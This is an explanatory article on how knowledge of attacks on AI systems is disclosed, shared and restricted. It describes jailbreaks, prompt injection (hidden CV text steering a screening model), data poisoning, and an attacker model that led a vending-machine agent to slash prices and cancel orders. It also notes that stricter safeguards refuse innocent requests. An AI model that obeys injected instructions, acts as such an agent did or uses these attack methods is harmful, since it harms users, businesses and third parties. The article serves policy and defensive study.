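# Knowledge of attacks on AI systems: disclosure and access control

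## What attack knowledge is and why it serves both sides

Attack knowledge is information that helps someone make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave. It ranges from the bare fact that a weakness exists to a finished tool for exploiting it. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm, because the same information an engineer needs to repair a system can help a criminal abuse it. People in software security have argued for decades over who should receive this kind of information, and when. AI companies, researchers and governments now face the same question, along with some difficulties that are milder or absent in ordinary software.

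In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the report went to xAI's safety address with partly blacked-out screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and the only response was an automated reply.

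Someone who discovers an attack and tells no one leaves the vulnerability open to whoever finds it next. Posting the attack on X, as many jailbreakers do, puts pressure on the company to fix it but also gives the method to anyone who wants to use it before then. Some companies pay for reports of attacks, but typically only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date. To tell other companies or a government, the finder first has to locate someone there whose job is to receive such reports.

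### Kinds of attack

Jailbreaks are only one kind of attack on AI. Much of the common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets past restrictions on what the model may output. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in untrusted text that reaches it alongside its legitimate instructions, so the attacker may be someone who never accesses the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. The model approves one candidate because their CV contains hidden text instructing it to.

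The other main kinds of attack are older than chatbots. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, such as a stop sign changed so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of a model's training data, which makes the finished model misbehave. In model extraction, the attacker obtains a model's architecture or parameters (the numbers it learned in training) without authorization.

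Prompt injections and jailbreaks tend to harm different people, which affects whom a finder should tell. A prompt injection usually harms the user or the user's employer, who can act on a warning, for instance by keeping an AI assistant out of the company's inbox. A jailbreak more often harms a stranger, the target of a fraud or a weapon, who gains no protection from learning how the jailbreak works.

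### Four levels of detail

Someone who finds a weakness in an AI system can disclose it at four levels of detail: that it exists, its general class, the technique for exploiting it, and a working artefact such as a finished prompt, a script or an altered copy of a model.

Just knowing that a weakness exists helps a regulator, or a business deciding how far to trust a chatbot. It also shows attackers that the weakness is worth searching for, though how much this helps them depends on how surprising the news is. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found every system it examined open to some form of bypass. After that finding, an attacker learns very little from hearing that one more chatbot has a jailbreak.

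Revealing even the general class of an attack helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose a finder reveals only that a coding assistant obeys instructions hidden in files it opens. Companies that use the assistant can restrict what it may do without waiting for the details. David C recommends this kind of precaution, advising companies to assume that text from outsiders can manipulate the model and to deny it any privilege those outsiders should not have. But an attacker also has far fewer possibilities to search. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) has a section titled "Releasing Partial Information Can Help Adversaries".

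The technique is an account of how the attack works, detailed enough for a competent reader to rebuild it. Defenders probably gain most here. They can reproduce the failure, test whether their own model shares it, and generate examples for training a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Detailed reports can also lead to quick fixes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported them, and more than a dozen findings from AISI led to changes in OpenAI's products, enforcement and classifier training. But published techniques also accumulate. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens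 to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining only simple techniques that were already public.

A working artefact removes the need for skill on both sides. A malicious user can run it without understanding why it works, and a defender can use it as a ready-made test to repeat after every update. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) extended other researchers' published jailbreak technique into an automated, open-source test of 25 cases, and found all nine models they tried vulnerable to some degree. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the last two levels as separate steps on a scale of "diffusion", which measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. On this scale, an openly published prompt spreads further than an openly published technique.

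With AI, going from knowing a technique to having a working attack can take little effort. An exploit for ordinary software is code that somebody has to write and get running, whereas a jailbreak may be a paragraph of plain English. A company can block a prompt it has seen, but the technique still works when the prompt is reworded, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases. A finder who publishes the technique and holds back only the finished prompt may therefore be withholding little.

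### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

In all the attacks described so far, the AI system is the target. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave out break-ins to the computers on which a model runs, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover.

Attacks made with AI differ from attacks on AI because the model is the tool and may be working exactly as its operator wants. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed the abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly used models to gather information, write and debug malicious software, and produce text for deceiving people. This mostly sped up familiar work. However, they describe JadePuffer, which appeared in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware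 operation that a language model carried out entirely.

The two kinds of attack knowledge are linked when a model has strong hacking skills and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. Anthropic's Mythos model had such skills, and in June 2026 the company released a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to CNAS, US officials heard later that month that staff at Amazon and some other firms had jailbroken it and apparently obtained material that would help in a cyberattack. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from access, and Anthropic cut off public access altogether. The jailbreak was an attack on AI that gave people help in attacking other people's software. The two sides disagreed about how much help it gave. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that its source was a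 highly credible partner. Outsiders had little evidence for judging between the two accounts.

Attackers can also use ordinary software flaws to attack AI systems. According to Burges Salmon, CAISI chained conventional security flaws with a hijack of ChatGPT Agent and succeeded in about half its attempts. People in both software security and AI security need to read findings like this.

### Three choices inherited from software security

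The institutions for handling such findings date from 1988. On 2 November that year the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, clogged the internet so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. Twelve days later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre is known as CERT/CC. DARPA (1988) announced the team as a focal point for "identification and repair of security vulnerabilities", reasoning that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in-house. William Scherlis, who helped lead DARPA's response to the worm, recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

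In November 1993 Scott Chasin, dissatisfied with CERT among others, started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. CERT/CC moved partway in the same direction in 2000 with a policy of releasing vulnerability information to the public, a practice that O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* calls controversial. Three positions on disclosure came out of these disputes.

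Supporters of full publication want all details of a flaw released as early as possible. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, so potential victims should know as much, and that vendors fix flaws faster under public pressure.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then informs the public after an agreed embargo. Its defenders argue, against the Bugtraq school, that unskilled attackers can exploit a published flaw, while most users can do nothing about it until a fix exists. To stop vendors from stalling, Google popularised fixed deadlines, commonly 90 days, after which the finder publishes whether or not a fix is ready. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what to do with the knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

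Secrecy is the remaining choice and the hardest to assess. CERT/CC observes that data on its outcomes are scarce because the flaws are by definition hidden. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes milder versions, including private disclosure, in which a vendor warns only its own customers, and partial disclosure, in which the public receives some of the information. Restricted groups also attract intruders. Hackers hunted for the archives of Zardoz, a vetted security list that ran from 1989 to 1991, and the private list where Linux distributors discussed unpatched flaws closed in 2011 after a security compromise.

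Much of the disagreement over disclosure depends on whether someone else is likely to find the same flaw independently. Secrecy gives only brief protection if they are, whereas publishing a flaw that others would not have found creates a new danger. The case for full publication is weaker for jailbreaks because the people at risk can seldom act on the news, though the argument that publication puts pressure on the vendor still holds. Coordinated disclosure needs a vendor that responds, and when Barton-Cooper tried it, the reply was an automated email.

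### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Even a willing vendor may be unable to fix an AI flaw the way a programmer fixes a bug. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping data and instructions separate. A language model does not separate the two, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Vassilev and colleagues likewise call many defences "empirical and limited in nature", meaning that engineers adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they must. CERT/CC acknowledges in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean for AI.

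A repair usually lowers an attack's success rate without eliminating it. Suppose an update cuts a jailbreak's success rate from one attempt in two to one in fifty. A single test would find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100, but an attacker making a hundred independent attempts would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Lempinen and colleagues insist on repeated test runs because models vary in this way. The arithmetic also suggests that cutting off users who keep trying may matter as much as the repair.

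Partial fixes can still be very useful. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic had a defence that survived more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do) without a universal jailbreak, although narrower ones turned up. Three months later, when a stronger attack method existed, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two figures do not show a trend, because they come from different companies' systems. Stricter safeguards also refuse more innocent requests, a drawback Anthropic accepted when it released Fable 5. Google has declined to run disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them takes long-term effort across disciplines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Both sides may be right, because a company can block a known class of attack quickly and still be years from blocking the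 classes nobody has reported.

One technique may also work on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on different companies' services, one on eight and the other on seven. CERT/CC rated them low in severity on their own but thought their reach raised the risk. It notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April. By then only DeepSeek had a statement on the page, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, though CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had altered their services. When ordinary programs share a flaw because they use the same faulty library, someone can repair the library, but eight separate chatbots have no such common part to fix. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure,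 accordingly classes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot change the copies people already have. It can only publish a better version and hope that they switch. Unpatched devices cause a similar problem in ordinary software, but their owners mostly want the patch. Someone who keeps an old model for its weak safeguards does not want a fix, and may also retrain the model until it no longer refuses, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a separate attack. An embargo gives the maker of an open-weight model time to strengthen the next release, but it does not protect the copies already downloaded.

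## Who holds attack knowledge

An embargo on disclosing a flaw is useful only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw, so its value depends on who else is looking for it. Company employees, government testers, academics, hobbyists and criminals all look for ways to make AI systems fail. Some have far more access to a system than others, and some would be worse off if they told anyone what they found.

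### Developers and the evaluators they invite

Developers' own red teams have the deepest access. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, its staff could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal policies behind its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helped them understand why an attack had succeeded or failed. The company also keeps old jailbreaks and tries them, with variations, on each new model. The old ones did no better against Astra than before, but a search for new techniques found others that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

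A red team reports to its employer. OpenAI's full report on Astra's safeguards went to an internal advisory group and to the company's leadership, who judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The public received a summary that left out details that might help attackers. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it also lets the company decide how serious its own flaws look to outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers tend to understate flaws because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They also cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Ignoring a flaw can also hurt a developer, as Anthropic found when a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's removal from the market.

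Contracted evaluators have more access than customers but less than employees. OpenAI invited four private firms to attack Astra through a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. It asked the firms for complete records so it could reproduce their attacks. OpenAI had worked with these firms over several releases, which gave them time to learn its policies and refine their methods. A firm that hopes for another contract also has some reason to avoid a public dispute with its client.

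Even a well-connected evaluator has limited influence over how developers respond to its findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers. In his experience, the companies listen, but they dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. Gray Swan, a company, builds automated attack tools and runs public attack contests. Like FAR.AI, it works with several competing developers, so these two organizations may be the first to notice that one weakness affects several products. However, a client's confidentiality terms can stop them from telling the other developers.

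### Government institutes and security agencies

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI have access that most outsiders lack. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave both institutes a near-final version of the model and another version that refused fewer hacking requests. With the less guarded version, testers can measure what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. OpenAI also describes AISI's testing of its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as an ongoing collaboration that is not tied to any one launch.

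Both institutes answer to governments and sell nothing, so they have little commercial reason to withhold what they learn. But they depend on developers' cooperation for their best access, which may make them careful about what they publish and when. AISI also produces its own attack knowledge. CNAS credits it with developing what was then the strongest known jailbreaking technique in February 2026, and AISI researchers described it in an openly available paper.

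Much less is public about security agencies. CNAS proposed in June 2026 that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. It also proposed that the two bodies set up a standing process for receiving and reproducing reported jailbreaks, because the US government had none. An agency like the NSA has mixed motives, because intelligence services have sometimes kept software flaws secret in order to use them, and they could be tempted to do the same with a way to manipulate a foreign government's AI agents.

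### Academics, hobbyists and bounty hunters

University researchers mostly work with open-weight models, whose internals they can examine, or with publicly available products. Some collect and study attacks already in circulation, as Xinyue Shen and colleagues did with jailbreak prompts in a 2024 paper that CNAS cites. Other laboratories do similar work on robots and vehicles. Academics answer to their universities, funders and reviewers, and their careers depend on publishing, so a finding they can never describe is worth little to them.

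Independent jailbreakers usually have only an ordinary account, and its terms may forbid what they are doing. They have no employer to answer to for their findings. They can gain money, a reputation or the satisfaction of forcing a fix, but these incentives conflict, because a bounty typically bars them from publishing the findings that would build their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that when OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News were largely hostile. One wrote that the work was squarely within their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". A company that requires an NDA can lose capable testers and never learn what they knew.

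Bounty programmes also influence which attacks people look for. Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000 in later rounds, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. It gave participants sample questions and the scoring guides, which improved the submissions. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, helped operate the programme. A July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI has since started its own bounties. Mozilla's 0DIN, launched in 2024, buys reports about other companies' models. Such a buyer can learn about flaws in many vendors' models without making any of those models.

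### Business partners, rivals and criminals

Cloud companies often sell access to another developer's model while building competing ones. Amazon is in this position with Anthropic, and some Amazon staff reportedly jailbroke Fable 5. Such a company has customers to protect and skilled security staff, and it may also benefit when a competitor's product looks unsafe. If it finds an attack, it could equally say nothing and check its own models for the same weakness.

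Large business customers may see attacks that the developer misses, because the attackers are using the customer's product. OpenAI has therefore made arrangements with customers whose users do a lot of cybersecurity work. Some of these customers let OpenAI keep and investigate content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, and others exchange threat information with OpenAI.

Criminals and armed groups need no special access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that these groups include Boko Haram. Such attackers can use an ordinary account, or an open-weight model running on a machine that no developer can monitor. They gain most by keeping a technique secret, since it loses value once the developer learns of it. Using it on a hosted model risks exposing it, because the developer's monitoring may record the attempt. Attackers can also buy techniques from others. According to Barton-Cooper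 and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a researcher with no legitimate and well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market.

### How much effort it takes to find a flaw

The best-documented figures come from Anthropic's bounty rounds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the classifiers that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions. The count of universal jailbreaks below covers attacks that succeeded on all eight.

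| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the lowest rate of successful attack for any approach the company had tested. That is correct, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none, assuming the attempts are independent. The same calculation cannot distinguish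 the final system from the two-stage system at all.

The people who enter a bounty are also not the strongest attackers. The table shows no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result in the table therefore means that the participants did not find a universal jailbreak with the rewards and time they were given.

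AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

Anthropic's 1,736 hours are the total time spent by all participants, including those who found nothing, whereas AISI's six hours are the time it took to develop one successful attack. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the 30 hours spent on its single high-risk attack, though that attack was not universal. AISI's testers were also specialists, and by April they had the technique from February. One team asked about weapons and the other about hacking.

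The time it takes to jailbreak a model can vary greatly with the subject of the request. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' deliberate investment in protecting a few subjects. A single estimate of the effort needed to jailbreak a model is therefore of little use unless it specifies the kind of request.

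Comparisons by one team are more informative. UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, for certain malicious requests, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, at least in the areas where developers concentrate. But the improvement has not been steady across releases. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

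Astra did better in September, when none of the four private firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to get past the safeguards and leave the model able to do useful work, so the firms could have found weaker jailbreaks that were not counted.

### AI agents as finders

All these figures depend on how many skilled people are available, and that limit is loosening. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. Its training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs of later-stage training. OpenAI tested it on a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, in which human red-teamers had tried to hijack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. The scenarios differed from those in its training, so it had learned skills general enough to apply to new ones.

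GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

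The contest does not show that a machine beats experts at jailbreaking the newest systems, because it covered prompt injection and GPT-5.1 was an old model by then. OpenAI also measured the result itself. But automated search now finds jailbreaks too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that intensive automated red-teaming had uncovered universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. One measured part of the search for jailbreaks of Astra took roughly 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the time spent running the model under attack.

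Human skill still matters, though probably for different work now that machines can try thousands of variations of an attack. People still have to decide which failures to look for, judge whether an answer would really help a criminal, and notice failures nobody had thought to define. Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary bugs in the software around a classifier could act as jailbreaks. They concluded that human testing must continue, because a company that relies on automated tests can end up with defences fitted to those tests.

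Automation also changes who can hold attack knowledge. When discovery depends on computing power, a large developer can build up a stock of attacks that no hobbyist or university could match. GPT-Red is a concentrated form of that knowledge, and OpenAI keeps it separate from its public models so that attackers cannot use it. If others build a similar system, they may find the same flaws independently, in which case those flaws will stay secret for less time.

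### How knowledge is pooled

Contests are one way that attack knowledge passes from the people who find it to others. Gray Swan's prompt injection contests produced a curated set of 1,810 attacks in the first months of 2026, which OpenAI used to compare models. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded was 8.5 per cent for Astra, with its safeguards on, and 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has a private equivalent of about 7,000 exchanges from its own red-teaming. When it tests classifiers on these exchanges, it leaves out material from any participant whose work was used in training, since a classifier would be expected to do well against attacks it was trained on.

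These collections go out of date. An attack is included because it worked on some earlier model, and later models may resist it without being safer against new attacks. Conversely, OpenAI warns that its older models' poor scores on its fixed set of jailbreaks, which came from AI attackers told to break those models, are little indication of how they behave in ordinary use. A collection is most useful for checking that known vulnerabilities have stayed fixed, and less useful for estimating how many others remain.

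Shared taxonomies pool knowledge at a more general level. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and technique, so that a bank and a software company can tell whether they are facing the same kind of attack. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025), Chang, Saade and colleagues at Cisco judged that ATLAS covered AI security well but omitted harmful content and systems of several cooperating agents. They were introducing a rival catalogue, which they rated as covering everything. It lists 19 attacker goals and 40 techniques, but not the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, because there are too many and they change too fast. A taxonomy can therefore circulate widely without giving anyone a working attack, but defenders need more than a taxonomy to test a system.

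Developers exchange more sensitive material through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of what the agreement covers. The arrangement is voluntary (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

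Outsiders do not know how much the Frontier Model Forum's members use its sharing system. The Forum's *Progress Update*, written after the agreement's first year, reports that the Forum had designed and set up the system. That does not show how many jailbreaks have passed through it, how quickly, or whether a report from one company has ever led another to fix its model. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking the companies to publish how much they use it. Members have a reason to hold back, since reporting a flaw in their own model means telling competitors about it. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing.

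### Who lacks the knowledge

The Forum's membership leaves out many developers who need what its members know. DeepSeek is not a member, although one of the jailbreaks CERT/CC described in 2025 also worked on its service. Smaller companies also lack the money for large bounties or for anything like GPT-Red. They can use published research and public taxonomies, but if a leading developer discovers a flaw that affects everyone, a small one may learn of it only when someone publishes or exploits it.

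Firms that build products on other companies' models are often in a worse position because they can't inspect or retrain the model. In a survey cited by Chang and colleagues, only 29 per cent of companies said they were fully equipped to deal with threats to AI. Knowing the general class of an attack would be enough for most of these firms to act on. Andon Labs got specific findings about its vending machine because OpenAI happened to have one in its office and decided to attack it, but most firms can't count on that kind of testing.

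Individual users need only a warning that their assistant can be hijacked. They have almost no way to find this out themselves, and a developer who knows may prefer not to tell them until a fix is ready.

Regulators need enough evidence to judge a company's account of a flaw. AISI and CAISI hold much of that evidence, but neither is a regulator, and their findings do not automatically reach the officials who make decisions. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, restricted Fable 5, yet Anthropic said at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

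## When publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders

If people who find attacks on AI systems published everything they discovered, small developers, business customers and regulators would know more about these attacks, but so would criminals. Whether defenders or attackers gain more varies from one finding to the next.

### What each side gains

One framework for judging when publication favors attackers grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and many of its critics also argued from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. *The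 Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asked whether arguments from software security hold for AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. A paper that repeats what attackers already know does little damage. Researchers sometimes argue that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that out of the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise, several laboratories could each justify publishing by pointing to the others.

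Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the finder releases. A working artefact extends it to people with almost no skill, while a bare insight mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves.

The same two tests apply to defenders. How much they gain from publication also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys, so owners could act on the warning only at great expense.

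Most of these tests favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for publication once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

### Whether software's openness carries over to AI

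Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

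That argument concerns the use of AI against society, and it does not apply directly to flaws in AI systems. A chatbot jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product that a company controls. A company that hosts its own model can fix the weakness for every user at once, but the fix may not last, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. A published jailbreak is therefore like a software flaw in that a fix can reach users quickly, but like the master-key problem in that the fix may be incomplete.

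The framework leads to different conclusions for other kinds of attack. A warning about prompt injection has more defensive value, because businesses can act on it before a fix exists. Keeping a jailbreak for an open-weight model secret may protect very little, because anyone able to retrain the model can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. The argument for secrecy is that no fix reaches the downloaded copies.

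Publishing an attack also helps attackers more when the finding is surprising. Another combination of simple public techniques tells them little, but few of them could have found a new technique on their own if it took specialists months to develop. Shevlane and Dafoe's caution seems right for discoveries of that kind, but too strong for the many jailbreaks that recycle familiar ideas.

### The reply that secrecy protects vendors

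Defenders of openness answer that secrecy often serves the company more than the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company can respond may cause serious harm, but they object to silence that continues afterwards. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Such terms leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Meanwhile, users of that company's model remain exposed to a known danger.

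Private reports can also fail to produce a fix. According to Digital Watch's *Experts urge stronger safeguards as jailbroken chatbots leak illegal data*, a team led by Lior Rokach and Michael Fire developed a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading models and notified the companies. The researchers found the response underwhelming, and some companies dismissed their concerns as out of scope. Researchers in that position have few ways to press for a fix other than publishing the attack.

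This reply is a convincing argument against permanent secrecy. Once a company has fixed a flaw, publishing the attack gives attackers little and lets customers judge how the company behaved. The argument is weaker when the fix is partial or other companies haven't fixed the flaw yet, because attackers can still use the details. Those are reasons to extend an embargo and tell the other companies, but not to make the embargo permanent.

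### A worked example

The choice between publishing an attack and reporting it privately depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an unfixed flaw causes one unit of harm for each day that attackers know about it. Publication informs attackers at once and leads to a fix in 30 days, so it causes 30 units of harm. A private report puts less pressure on the company, which takes 45 days to fix the flaw, but attackers do no harm in that time unless they discover it independently.

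If attackers rediscover the flaw at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that they know of it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up that chance over the 45 days gives an expected harm of 45 − (1 − e^(−45*r*))/*r*.

| Rediscovery rate per day | Expected harm if published | Expected harm if reported privately |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 8.8 |
| 6.3% | 30 | about 30 |
| 10% | 30 | about 35 |

Publishing is better only when attackers would probably have found the flaw within a couple of weeks. Publishing a flaw that they would have found slowly is also the larger of the two possible mistakes. It wastes about 21 units at the 1 per cent rate, whereas staying quiet about a flaw they already know wastes at most 15, the difference between a 45-day and a 30-day fix.

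If the company were slow and a private report took 180 days to produce a fix, expected harm at the 1 per cent rate would be about 97 units, and publication would be far better. At that rate, the two options are equal when the private fix takes about 89 days. A deadline is therefore very important to coordinated disclosure, because it gives the finder most of the benefit of secrecy without having to trust the company indefinitely.

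If no fix is possible, secrecy can only postpone the harm. If the chance of rediscovery each day is *r*, the average wait is 1/*r* days, which is 100 days at 1 per cent and 10 days at 10 per cent. Secrecy delays the harm by at most this long on average, because the secret may also leak. The delay could still be useful if defenders use it to prepare, for example by removing the system's access to a dangerous function.

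The model omits several things that could reverse its results. Users who hear of a flaw may protect themselves. If their precautions halved the daily harm, publication would lead to 15 units of harm, and it would become the better choice at a rediscovery rate of only about 1.9 per cent. But publication may also attract many attackers, whereas a criminal who rediscovers a flaw has reason to keep it private. If public knowledge tripled the daily harm, publication would lead to 90 units of harm, and a private report, which can never lead to more than 45, would always be better. The model also treats a fix as complete and leaves out other companies' products.

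A finder therefore most needs to know the rediscovery rate, which is hard to estimate. For ordinary software, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private stock of more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year, or less than 0.02 per cent a day. In the model, a private report would be far better than publication at that rate. Jailbreaks are probably much easier to rediscover, given how many turn up in contests, and automated attackers will push the rate higher.

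### What happened when software flaws became public

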